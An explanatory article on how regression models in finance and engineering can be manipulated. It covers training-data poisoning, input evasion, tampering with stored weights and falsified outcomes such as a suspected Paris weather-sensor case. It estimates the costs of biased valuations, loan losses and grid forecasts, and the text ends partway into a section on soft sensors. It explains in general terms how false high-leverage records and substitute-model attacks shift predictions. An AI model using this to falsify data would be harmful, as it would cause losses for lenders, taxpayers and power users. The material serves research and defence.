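# Manipulation of Regression Models in Finance and Engineering

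## What is a regression model, and what does it mean to manipulate one?

A regression model is a formula, fitted to past examples, that predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, the value of a house, tomorrow's demand for electricity, or the hours of life left in an engine. Classification, a related method, predicts a category instead, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". Banks lend and grid operators schedule power stations based on predicted numbers, so some people stand to gain when those numbers are wrong. Manipulating a regression model means making its predictions wrong on purpose. Manipulators often do this by tampering with the data the model learns from, which security researchers call poisoning.

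### Fitting a line to house prices

Suppose a valuer has records of five house sales. Each record pairs an input, here the floor area, with an outcome, here the price in thousands of pounds. The simplest regression model draws a straight line through them:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the floor area, w is the weight (how much each extra square metre adds to the price) and b is a constant. With several inputs, such as floor area, age and distance to a station, each has its own weight, and w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. For the five sales below, the best line has w = 2.4 and b = 34.

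| Floor area (m²) | Recorded price (£000) | Prediction (£000) | Residual (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 160 | 154 | 6 |
| 70 | 190 | 202 | −12 |
| 90 | 260 | 250 | 10 |
| 110 | 290 | 298 | −8 |
| 130 | 350 | 346 | 4 |

A house of 100 m², which is not among the records, comes out at £274,000.

The last column holds the residuals. A residual is the recorded outcome minus the model's prediction for that record. Squaring the five residuals and averaging them gives the mean squared error, or MSE, which is 72 here. The "best line" is the one given by the method of least squares, which picks the w and b that make the MSE as small as possible. Any other line through these five sales has a larger MSE. Because of the squaring, a residual of 12 counts four times as much as a residual of 6, so the records that fit worst have the most effect on where the line goes. Someone can exploit this with a false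 record, especially one whose inputs lie far from the average, which gives it what statisticians call leverage.

Ridge regression and LASSO are two common variants that change what the fitting procedure minimises. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, which keeps them small. LASSO adds a penalty on their absolute values, which tends to push the less useful weights to exactly zero. A neural network can also do regression if its output is a number, and it can fit curved relationships that a straight line cannot.

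### Four places to tamper

A person who wants the valuer to reach a different figure can try four methods, which differ in how widespread their damage is.

Tampering with the training data, the past records the valuer fits the model to, changes the line itself. An invented sale, or a real one with an altered price, affects every later valuation until someone finds the false record and refits the model. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) is the first systematic study of such attacks on linear regression, and it uses the word "poisoning" only for attacks on training data.

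Input manipulation, which security papers call evasion, means falsifying the data fed into a model when it makes a prediction, without changing the model itself. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of two houses that are identical except that one is 1 km from the nearest railway station and the other is 4 km away. The nearer house is valued at £500,000 and the farther one at considerably less, so the farther one's owner understates the distance. Only that house's valuation is wrong, but the error can be large. In an experiment on wine data in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), input manipulation raised an undefended model's typical error (the square root of its MSE) from 0.75 to over 15. The best defended model's error rose only from 0.79 to 0.96.

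Someone with access to the computer that stores the model can manipulate it without using false data. Changing the stored weight from 2.4 to 2.6 would add £20,000 to the valuation of every 100 m² house. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this "model poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It finds the method most prevalent where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and where a supplier of model technology inserts malicious code. NIST uses "poisoning" more broadly than the regression papers, where the word alone means only falsifying training data.

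Another kind of manipulation leaves the model and all its data intact and falsifies the outcome by which people later judge the prediction. A suspected case came up in Paris in April 2026. The betting platform Polymarket was settling wagers on the city's daily high with readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to the national forecasting office, Météo-France. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April the readings suddenly jumped, by 4 °C and 5 °C, and each jump set the high for the day. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the second jump took 12 minutes, the two days' contracts had drawn about $1.4 million in bets, and one trader made over $21,000 on 15 April. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering. Nobody had confirmed the cause when CNN published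 *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). If someone did tamper with the sensor, a gambler who relied on a perfect temperature model would have lost.

These methods overlap. If someone fakes a temperature reading to win a bet, the reading may stay in the weather archive. A forecaster who later fits a model to that archive would then be training it on a false record, even though no one meant to manipulate the model.

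### How researchers describe an attacker

An attack that works for someone who knows everything about a model may fail for someone who has only a spreadsheet of data. Papers on poisoning therefore begin by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 poisoning papers, describes this scheme in the most detail, and the regression papers use much the same one.

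Poisoning can be indiscriminate or targeted. Indiscriminate poisoning makes predictions worse in general, which would suit a rival who wants to discredit the valuer. Security researchers also call it an availability attack, because a model that nobody can trust is effectively unavailable. Targeted poisoning, or an integrity attack, changes particular predictions and leaves the others mostly intact. A developer selling twenty flats on one street would need this kind, so that the model overvalues those flats while its other valuations look normal. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses this distinction to classify attacks.

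Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, also separate attackers who accept any error from attackers who need a specific kind, such as an overestimate. This distinction matters a great deal for fraud, but MSE doesn't capture it. Adding £10,000 to all five valuations in the table raises the MSE from 72 to 172, and so does subtracting £10,000, although the first error benefits the seller and the second benefits the buyer. Both Jagielski and colleagues and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues test only indiscriminate attacks and score them by MSE, so their results are a better guide to the damage a saboteur could do than to the money a fraudster could make.

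In the worst case, a "white-box" attacker knows the training data, the learning method and the fitted weights. Few outsiders know this much. Researchers study this case mainly because a defence that withstands it should withstand weaker attackers too. A more ordinary attacker has only similar data, such as public sale prices from the same town. This attacker can fit a substitute model to that data, design false records that harm the substitute, and hope that they do comparable harm to the real model.

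The labels for this middle ground are inconsistent. Jagielski and colleagues call an attacker "black-box" if they lack the training data but know the inputs and the learning method. NIST reserves that term for attackers who know almost nothing about the system and can at most send it queries, and it calls partial knowledge "gray-box". Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, assume an attacker who does not know even what type of regression model the victim uses, has a smaller substitute dataset and controls only the records they contribute. This describes a real data supplier fairly well, so results under this assumption deserve more weight than white-box results when judging what could happen in practice.

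An attacker's reach is which parts of a record they can falsify, and in how many records. A buyer and seller who declare an inflated price falsify the outcome. An owner who misreports a house's floor area but not its sale price falsifies an input. A contributor who makes up whole sales controls both. The attacker also controls both inputs and outcomes in the experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues and by Jagielski and colleagues, though Jagielski and colleagues keep every false value within the range of the genuine data.

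The number of false records enters as the poisoning rate, their share of all the training records. If an attacker adds p false records to n genuine ones, the rate is

p / (n + p)

so 20 invented sales among 980 real ones make a rate of 2%. Müller and colleagues tested that very rate on a dataset about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and they had a reason for it: 59 contributors had built the dataset, so an average member had supplied 1.7% of the records.

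Researchers disagree about how high a rate is realistic. Cinà and colleagues class rates of up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely went above 20%, because one participant in a crowdsourcing project, for example, controls only a small part of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for sensors. A plant typically buys its devices from a few suppliers, and many of the devices share the same weakness, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many more with almost no extra effort. Both positions seem right about their own kind of data, since a high rate is hard to believe for house sales from hundreds of unconnected sellers but easy to believe for two hundred identical thermometers.

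### Why a number is not a category

In classification, an attacker who falsifies a record's outcome can only choose another category, such as "not spam" for a spam email. In regression the outcome is continuous, so the false value can be wrong by any amount. If the attacker raises the recorded price of the largest house in the table from £350,000 to £400,000, least squares gives a steeper line, and the valuation of the 100 m² house rises from £274,000 to £289,000. A false price of £450,000 raises the valuation to £304,000, still with only one false record. That record is one of five, a poisoning rate of 20%, and a model with thousands of records would move far less. The classification attacks that Jagielski and colleagues started from fixed each false record's category at the outset and then adjusted only its inputs. Choosing the false outcome together with the inputs made their regression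 attacks significantly stronger.

An attacker can change data only as far as it remains plausible. Müller and colleagues point out that a room temperature of −400 °C would be easy to spot, and Benfield and colleagues make the same point about an owner who claims that a distant house is right beside the station.

The other difference is what counts as success. An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it pushes a case across the boundary between two categories. A regression model has no such boundary, so even a small shift in its output can benefit the manipulator. Benfield and colleagues write the manipulator's target as z = y + ν, where y is the honest valuation and ν is the extra amount the manipulator chooses. Raising the valuation of a £500,000 house by one per cent adds £5,000. A shift this small is hard to notice because the valuer's model is typically off by about £8,500 even without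 manipulation (the square root of its MSE of 72).

Despite these differences, Cinà and colleagues found that the vast majority of research on poisoning deals with classifiers, mainly of images. Research on input manipulation also takes its terms from classification, even for tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, formally defines a manipulated input as one that makes a classifier give the wrong label. In 2020, Müller and colleagues found only one earlier paper on poisoning regression, the one by Jagielski and colleagues. They missed several others, which *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) cites, though it too calls the field "relatively unexplored". In 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues still found little research on poisoning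 regression, and added that most existing studies assume an attacker who wants maximum damage and does not mind getting caught.

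## Where does finance rely on regression models, and what would false predictions cost?

Lenders, property valuers, investment funds and insurers all commit money based on predicted numbers, often from simpler models than the word "AI" suggests. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75% of firms reported using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as becoming a central part of the financial system. Neither finding shows how many firms use regression models, because "AI" here includes the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which made up 17% of the British uses, and may leave out linear formulas that banks have used for decades. There is better evidence for particular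 uses, especially lending and house valuation.

### Loan pricing and expected loss

Before a lender sets an interest rate, it estimates what it will lose on such a loan on average. The standard formula multiplies three predictions:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure is the amount the borrower owes at default, and loss given default is the share of it the lender never recovers. With a 2% chance of default, a 40% loss and £10,000 owing, the expected loss is £80. The lender charges an interest rate that covers this loss, its funding and running costs, and a profit margin. The inputs are the borrower's income, debts and repayment history, and the value of any collateral.

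Loss and exposure are amounts, so ordinary regression suits them. The probability of default is a borderline case, because past loans are labelled only "defaulted" or "repaid". Banks commonly estimate it with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The loan's price depends on this estimate, so if false data lowered it from 2% to 1.5%, the calculated expected loss would fall to £60 and the lender would undercharge.

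Cometa's *FinTech and Traditional Banks* compares traditional banks with online lenders. The banks use logistic regression and scorecards (tables that assign points for each feature of an applicant) and take days or weeks to decide. The online lenders use tree ensembles and neural networks on transaction and behavioural data and decide in minutes. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts records with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one number for each final group.

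Large eurozone banks are moving the same way, though slowly. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors held with 13 of these banks, where tree-based models dominated credit scoring. Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten were about 67% of all the large banks that reported using such a model, which implies a total of roughly 15 out of the 110 banks in the ECB's data. Even these banks often kept their older tools running alongside the new ones.

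None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so a false record has no effect on the model until staff next refit it. Supervisors found a weakness at this stage, as only a few of the banks reported effectively applying their data management standards to AI models. People still make most of the larger lending decisions, but the ECB describes the approval of small retail loans as automated "sometimes" on one slide and "often" on another.

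A borrower gains if the predicted loss is too low, and so does a broker paid a commission on each approval. A rival lender gains if it is too high, because good customers will find a cheaper loan elsewhere. The bank's own managers can also gain from a low prediction. Supervisors let some large banks use their own models of default and loss to calculate the capital they must hold, so a lower prediction frees money for lending or dividends. Finadium's *ECB updates internal models guide for revised Basel framework* describes the new section on machine learning in the ECB's guide to such models.

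### How automated valuation models work

An automated valuation model estimates a property's value from property and sales data, without a site visit. One of the best documented is used by the assessor of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The office publishes the code, and Posit's *Open Source Property Assessment* (2023) puts the property taxes the model helps allocate at $16 billion.

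The Cook County Assessor's Office's *model-res-avm* (2023) describes the procedure. Staff assemble past sales, each with a price and details of the home such as floor area, bedrooms, location, flood risk and noise. They fit the model to all but the most recent 10% of those sales, then measure its error on that 10%. The model then estimates what every home in the county would have sold for in the previous year, and valuation staff do a desk review of the results. The office fits a new model each year and, as it explains in *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025), uses it to reassess a third of the county.

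From 2009 to 2018 the county used a separate linear regression for each township. After two years of mixing methods, it switched in 2021 to a single county-wide tree ensemble built with LightGBM, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM was more accurate than the penalised linear models and small neural networks the office had also tried, but the office concedes in *Finding comps* that its results are hard to explain. Since 2025 homeowners have been able to look up the five sales that mattered most to their valuation. A false sale on that list could change one home's valuation a good deal while barely moving the county's average.

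Linear models also remain in use elsewhere because they are easy to explain. Jorgensen and Jorgensen (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Create High Performance Models for AVM*, credit linear regression with making mass appraisal possible over large and varied areas. An assessor can use the weight on floor area to show an owner how much each square metre added to the appraised value.

The American property website Zillow went further than Cook County when it replaced thousands of regional models with one national neural network in June 2021, according to its *Building the Neural Zestimate*. Its price estimate, the Zestimate, now covers 116 million homes. The inputs come from tax assessors, estate agents' listing services and homeowners, who can correct the recorded facts about their own property. Zillow recalculates the estimates several times a week, though it may not refit the network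 each time. The network also produces a range of likely prices, and Zillow withholds the estimate when that range is too wide.

Zillow's estimates had a median error in 2025 of 1.8% for homes listed for sale and 7.2% for unlisted homes, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to US regulators. The error is lower for listed homes largely because a listing contains strong hints about the eventual price. In figures Zillow published in July 2025, about 17% of estimates for unlisted homes were more than 20% away from the sale price, so a deliberate shift of 5% would not stand out.

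Mortgage lenders use automated valuations to check or replace human appraisals, and a US rule in force since October 2025 requires them to guard against manipulated data. Zillow, however, warns that its Zestimate is not an appraisal and that most lenders will want a professional one. Sellers and mortgage applicants gain from a valuation that is too high, while buyers gain from one that is too low. Owners also gain from a low valuation at tax time, because it shifts part of their bill onto their neighbours, so the same owner may well want a high figure from one model and a low figure from another.

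### Returns and volatility

Investment funds mainly predict the returns and volatility of securities. A security's return is the percentage by which its price rises or falls over a period such as a minute, day or month, and its volatility is how widely those returns vary. The inputs include past prices, trading volumes, company accounts, interest rates and news. A fund uses the predicted return to choose which security to buy and the predicted volatility to decide how much of it to buy.

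Linear models survive here partly because the signal is so faint. A model that explains 1% of the variation in monthly returns can be worth having, and a flexible model fitted to data this noisy easily mistakes noise for a pattern. Tree ensembles and neural networks have gained ground where firms have enough data to restrain them. Volatility is easier to predict, since turbulent days come in clusters, and a standard model called GARCH captures this in one line:

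tomorrow's variance = a + b × (today's return)² + c × (today's variance)

Variance is the square of volatility. Analysts fit a, b and c to past returns, and may refit them anywhere from daily to a few times a year, but the forecast changes with each day's price.

In a hypothetical example, a trader may hold any position that would lose no more than £233,000 on 99 days out of 100. If returns follow a bell curve and the predicted daily volatility is 1%, the limit allows a position of £10 million, because 2.33 × 1% × £10 million is £233,000. If the model wrongly predicts 0.8%, the same limit allows £12.5 million. The trader's possible bonus grows with the position, while the firm bears the extra risk. Someone selling options would prefer a prediction that is too high, because buyers pay more for options when they expect large price swings.

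Researchers inside a fund may also gain from false predictions if their pay depends on how their models perform. US prosecutors allege that a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma altered models for this reason. Funds keep their methods secret, so there is less public evidence about them than about banks. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that a UK forum of regulators and firms planned to examine high-stakes uses of AI, including trading and credit assessment, in a report later that year.

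### Insurance premiums

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what the customer will cost. Car insurers predict that cost from inputs such as the driver's age, address, vehicle, mileage and claims record. Actuaries often fit one model to the number of claims and another to their average size, then multiply the two predictions. A driver with 0.05 expected claims a year, at £4,000 each, has an expected cost of £200, to which the insurer adds expenses and profit.

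Insurers usually set premiums with a generalised linear model, an extension of linear regression. In the form they favour, each feature multiplies the prediction instead of adding to it, so a certain postcode might multiply a premium by 1.2. The whole tariff fits into a table that managers and regulators can read line by line. Many insurers now run tree ensembles alongside this model, or use them to find patterns worth adding to the table. According to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), British firms expected insurance to have the largest growth in machine-learning applications. Insurers commonly refit their models about once a year, because claims take months to arrive and settle.

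Customers gain from a premium that is too low, and an insurer can gain from one that is too high until its customers shop around. Those it overcharges then leave for a rival, while those it undercharges stay. An insurer whose prices are right on average can therefore still end up charging too little overall for the policies it keeps.

### What honest error cost Zillow

Nobody manipulated Zillow's models. The company's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, is useful here because its annual report puts a price on ordinary forecasting error.

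Zillow bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Online Marketplaces reported that it used the Zestimate as its initial cash offer for some of them. But Zillow needed to predict the price a home would fetch three to six months later, and on its November 2021 earnings call Zillow (2021) said its goal was to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. That left little room for error in a volatile market. Carlson (2021), in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow’s real estate stumbles*, notes that US house prices had risen by nearly 20% in the year to August, the fastest rise in the history of the Case-Shiller index.

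In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

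Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports that the segment containing Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax that year, on revenue of $6.0 billion. That figure overstates the cost of bad predictions, since the same segment had lost $320 million in 2020, before the trouble started, and the company also blamed renovation bottlenecks, the pandemic and shortages of labour and materials. The year's write-down of $407.9 million is a better measure, because Zillow attributed it to "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices" than it could expect to recover after selling costs.

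The revised forecast also seems to have been wrong, this time by being too pessimistic. In November Zillow expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, but the year's write-down was only about $104 million above the third-quarter figure. In February Zillow (2022) told shareholders that the remaining homes were selling faster and on better terms than it had projected.

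The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest. That is roughly 6% of the year's average selling price of $387,600. An error of that size would have been unremarkable for a single house, since the Zestimate's median error for off-market homes was 7.26% at the time. Zillow lost so much because its errors were mostly in the same direction, on thousands of houses it had bought.

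### A 5% bias across a lender's mortgages

The same arithmetic applies to a mortgage lender if someone has biased its valuation model upward. All the numbers in this example are invented. The lender has 10,000 mortgages, each on a home truly worth £200,000, and lends 90% of the model's valuation. Two per cent of the borrowers default. The lender recovers £160,000 from the sale of each defaulter's home, after a dip in prices, a forced-sale discount and legal fees.

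| | Accurate model | Model biased upward by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | £200,000 | £210,000 |
| Loan | £180,000 | £189,000 |
| Loan to value, on the lender's books | 90% | 90% |
| Loan to value, in truth | 90% | 94.5% |
| Loss on each default | £20,000 | £29,000 |
| Loss on 200 defaults | £4.0 million | £5.8 million |

A bias of 5% raises the losses by 45%. The home brings in £160,000 either way, so the lender loses the extra £9,000 on each defaulted loan. The lender has also charged too little interest, because its books show a safer loan than it made. The estimate of £5.8 million is probably low, since borrowers with less of their own money in a home tend to default more often. If the default rate rose from 2% to 2.3%, the losses would reach £6.7 million. Cautious lending removes most of the danger. At 60% of the valuation, the loans would be £120,000 without the bias and £126,000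 with it, and the lender would recover both in full.

Now suppose the model values one £200,000 home at £400,000 but is otherwise accurate. The lender advances £360,000, the borrower defaults, and the lender loses £200,000, which is £180,000 more than it would have lost with an accurate valuation. The small bias costs ten times as much. The large error is also far easier to catch, because anyone who compares the house with its neighbours will notice it.

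Random errors do much less harm than a bias of the same size. If the model overvalued half the homes by 5% and undervalued the other half by 5%, the losses per default would be £29,000 and £11,000, which average to the original £20,000. More generally, when errors are independent and centred on zero, their total grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Over 10,000 valuations, errors that are typically £20,000 each add up to around £2 million in one direction or the other, while a constant bias of £10,000 adds up to £100 million.

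These errors cancel out only if customers accept low and high valuations alike, and often they don't. A borrower whose home the model undervalues can go to another lender, while one whose home it overvalues has good reason to stay. Zillow probably faced the same problem, since owners could refuse its low offers and take its high ones. A model that is unbiased across all homes can therefore be biased across the homes a company lends on or buys.

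A lender can look for bias by comparing valuations with later sale prices. If individual errors are typically 10%, chance typically moves the average error over 400 independent sales by about half a percentage point, so a 5% bias would be clear. The same bias would be much harder to see in the twenty flats of a single developer, where chance typically moves the average by 2.2 points. The comparison also depends on genuine sale prices. Cook County, for example, tests its model on the latest tenth of the same sales records that supply its training data, so if false sales had entered those records throughout, a biased model could appear accurate in the test.

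## Where does engineering rely on regression models, and what would false predictions cost?

Engineers use regression models to schedule power stations, plan repairs, run chemical plants and forecast the weather. Engineering systems usually have a physical safeguard against a wrong prediction, such as a spare power station or a relief valve, whereas in finance a wrong prediction often leads directly to a bad loan or purchase. The harm from a false prediction in engineering depends largely on whether the safeguard works independently of the prediction.

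| Use | Inputs | Predicted number | Action that follows | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid forecasting | Weather forecasts, time of day, recent demand and output | Megawatts (MW) for each hour of tomorrow | Operators schedule power stations | Reserve stations, imports, controlled power cuts |
| Remaining useful life | Temperatures, pressures, vibration, hours or flights since overhaul | Hours or flights until failure | Engineers repair or replace the machine | Inspections, alarms, fixed life limits |
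| Soft sensing | Flows, temperatures and pressures in a plant | A quantity such as the sulphur in diesel | A controller or operator adjusts the process | Laboratory samples, separate shutdown systems |
| Weather forecasting | Satellite, balloon, aircraft and ground observations | Temperature, wind, rain | Grid operators, repair crews and the public change their plans | Forecasters' judgement, and little after that |

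### Forecasting for the grid

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, and some power stations take a day or more to start. Operators therefore choose most of the stations they will run a day ahead, using forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. They cover any forecast error with reserves, which are stations and batteries they pay to stand ready.

These forecasts are accurate. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, had an average hourly error of 1.73% in January 2026 and 1.87% at the daily peak (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). European grid operators still forecast better than the newest general-purpose forecasting models. *EnergyBench* (2026) compared the two on demand, wind and solar output over 18 days in October and November 2026, and the two closest single models had 11% and 13% more error than the operators.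 The lead is narrow, with margins of uncertainty that reach down to about zero.

A steady gap between forecast and measurement does not prove tampering. *EnergyBench* notes that one operator's day-ahead forecast for wind in western Denmark has run at about 0.8 of measured output for two years, because the two figures refer to different quantities.

A model's refitting schedule determines how long a false record affects it. *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (2026), a simulation using Californian and Texan data, re-estimates its predictor at every forecast from the latest 30 days. A day of false data would drop out within a month, but until then it would make up a thirtieth of the training data. A model fitted to five years of records would keep that day for years but give it far less weight.

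### What a missing megawatt costs

*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) points out that grid operators must consider the direction of a forecast error, which mean squared error (MSE) doesn't measure. If the demand forecast is too high, the operator runs power stations it doesn't need and wastes fuel. If it is too low, the operator must buy power at short notice or, in the worst case, cut customers off.

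In an example with invented prices, each missing megawatt costs £300 an hour in emergency purchases and each surplus megawatt costs £30 an hour in wasted fuel. A forecast 1,000 MW too low then costs £300,000 an hour, and one 1,000 MW too high costs £30,000 an hour.

An operator who knows this schedules more than the forecast. An extra megawatt saves £300 if it is needed and wastes £30 if not, so it is worth adding if the chance of needing it is above 30 / (300 + 30), or about 9%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 MW, the cheapest margin above the forecast is 668 MW. The table shows the average results with that margin, before and after someone biases the forecast by 500 MW.

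| Schedule | Average shortage (MW) | Average surplus (MW) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast, no margin | 199 | 199 | £65,800 |
| Honest forecast plus 668 MW | 21 | 689 | £27,000 |
| Forecast biased 500 MW too low, plus 668 MW | 127 | 294 | £46,900 |
| Forecast biased 500 MW too high, plus 668 MW | 2 | 1,169 | £35,600 |

The operator's margin offsets much of the harm from the low bias. A missing megawatt costs ten times as much as a surplus one without the margin, but with it the low bias adds only a little over twice as much cost as the high bias. However, the low bias uses up protection the operator had bought for ordinary bad days, and the average shortage rises sixfold.

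The same reasoning works in reverse for a solar farm operator who promises output in advance and pays a penalty when it falls short. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) sets the penalty for each unit of over-promising at r times the penalty for under-promising. The cheapest promise is then the level that actual output falls below with probability 1 / (1 + r). With r = 3, the operator should promise an amount they expect to miss one time in four. In the paper's ranking of models by this penalty, a model with a larger squared error incurred a lower penalty than one with a smaller squared error.

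In simulations of a simplified German grid, *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) also found that steadily improving forecast accuracy did not systematically reduce the cost of running power stations. Training the forecasting model to directly minimise that cost reduced it by 2.8%, even though the model's forecasts scored 18.5% worse on accuracy. An attack that barely changed the MSE could therefore be expensive if its errors all left too little power scheduled at peak hours.

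At a small scale, almost nothing may be at stake. *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (2026) studied a community microgrid with about a thousand households, where demand forecasts were worth A$326 a year in total. Perfect forecasts would have added another A$289. Sabotage that made the forecasts useless would cost each household about 33 cents a year, though forecasts that misled the controller could be worse than having none.

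### A storm that was warmer than forecast

A case from January 2026 gives some idea of the cost of a large honest error. On 22 January, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, PJM forecast that demand would peak at 147 gigawatts on the morning of the 27th, above its winter record of 144. Demand never went much above 140 gigawatts during the event. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the error to temperatures on the 27th that were 6 °F warmer than forecast and to the closure of schools and government offices.

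PJM had little chance to correct the mistake. Gas for the weekend had to be arranged early, so PJM had to commit power stations by 9 a.m. on 23 January for the period up to the morning of the 27th. Even the ordinary day-ahead forecast is due by 1 p.m., hours before schools tend to announce closures (between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.).

*Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, puts uplift over ten days at $805 million. Uplift is what a grid operator pays generators that follow its instructions when their market revenue does not cover their costs. Power averaged $362 per megawatt-hour when bought a day ahead and $290 in the real-time market.

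Only part of the $805 million can be due to the forecast. Gas prices were extreme, some stations couldn't start reliably in the cold, and the monitor blames the early scheduling mainly on weak rules about what a power station must be able to do. The precautions also helped limit outages caused by fuel problems, which peaked at about 1,600 MW, compared with 9,500 MW in Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. FERC (2025), the US federal energy regulator, had already noted that extreme weather and operators' precautions were increasing uplift in recent winters.

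Uplift covers costs, so it isn't all profit, but the owner of a station that would otherwise stand idle can still gain from a forecast that is too high. Fifty-one generating units in northern Illinois received $247 million of the total.

PJM had coped with the opposite error a month earlier. In the cold spell of 12–16 December 2025, temperatures fell below the forecast, but according to PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) there was enough generation to cover demand, reserves and exports.

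### When reserves absorb the error, and when they don't

Human operators also add their own margin to demand forecasts. In 2025, operators at CAISO, California's main grid operator, raised the forecast for the hour before 7 p.m. by an average of about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market, according to its market monitor's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). These increases protect against a forecast that is too low, but they helped push 15-minute prices above 5-minute prices. When demand peaked that year at 44,506 MW, CAISO also needed about 3,400 MW of operating reserve and fast-responding capacity.

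But regression models size some of the reserves too. California uses quantile regression, which predicts a high or low percentile instead of an average, to estimate how wrong its forecasts could be and how much flexible capacity to hold. The resulting reserve was meant to cover 97.5% of errors in each direction but covered fewer. The relationship between the model's inputs and the errors was statistically significant in only 31% of intervals. If someone falsified the records behind both the forecasting model and the reserve model, the forecast could be wrong and the reserve too small on the same day.

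Reserves also suit errors that last for hours. A bias that persists for months can empty them before they are needed, as *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) found for Brazil, which gets much of its electricity from dams. If forecasts of river flow are too optimistic, operators release too much water. By the time they adjust, the reservoirs are low, and operators must run the costliest fuel-burning stations or cut customers off. Over 2,000 simulations, the average five-year cost with persistently optimistic forecasts was about seven times that of the alternative policy. That multiple is a simulated result and depends heavily on the price assigned to power cuts, but the mechanism is convincing because the reservoir is both the fuel supply and the reserve.

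### An engine's remaining life

Airlines and engine makers monitor jet engines in service, and factories monitor pumps, turbines and bearings. A model compares each machine's readings with those of earlier machines that wore out, and predicts how many hours or flights the machine has left.

If the model underestimates an engine's remaining life, the airline removes a healthy engine, pays for a workshop visit and a replacement engine sooner than necessary, and loses some useful life. The life the engine had left limits that loss. If the model overestimates the remaining life, the engine may fail in service. That could lead to a cancelled flight, a part that breaks and wrecks the parts around it, or an accident, and these losses have no comparable limit.

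Researchers often penalize overestimates of an engine's remaining life more than underestimates. A common scoring rule for NASA's simulated jet-engine data gives exp(d/10) − 1 penalty points to a prediction that is d flights too long, and exp(d/13) − 1 to one that is d flights too short. An error of 30 flights adds about 19 points if the prediction is too long and 9 if it is too short. That ratio seems modest compared with the real difference between wasting a month of an engine's life and having the engine fail.

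Refitting the model tends to be slow because it needs records of machines that have run until they failed, and maintenance crews try to prevent failure. When the training set has few such records, each one has more influence on the model, so a false one does more damage.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues list the monitoring of aircraft engines among the "mission-critical" uses of regression. A manipulated model would be much more likely to waste an airline's money than to cause a crash, because aviation safety doesn't depend on the model's predictions alone. Regulators set a maximum number of flights for the rotating parts whose failure would be most dangerous, and airlines must retire those parts on time whatever a model predicts. Airlines also continue scheduled inspections, pilots see warnings of abnormal temperature or vibration, and an airliner can keep flying if one engine fails.

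An unattended pump or a remote wind turbine has fewer safeguards against a false prediction. Owners often buy a predictive model so that they can inspect the machine less frequently, so part of the saving comes from removing inspections that would have caught the error.

### Soft sensors

Some quantities in a chemical plant are too slow or expensive to measure continuously. Technicians may have to test diesel for sulphur in a laboratory, while the flow through the pipe changes by the minute. A soft sensor is a regression model that estimates such a quantity from readings the plant already has. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) cites examples for ultra-low-sulphur diesel and fermentation.

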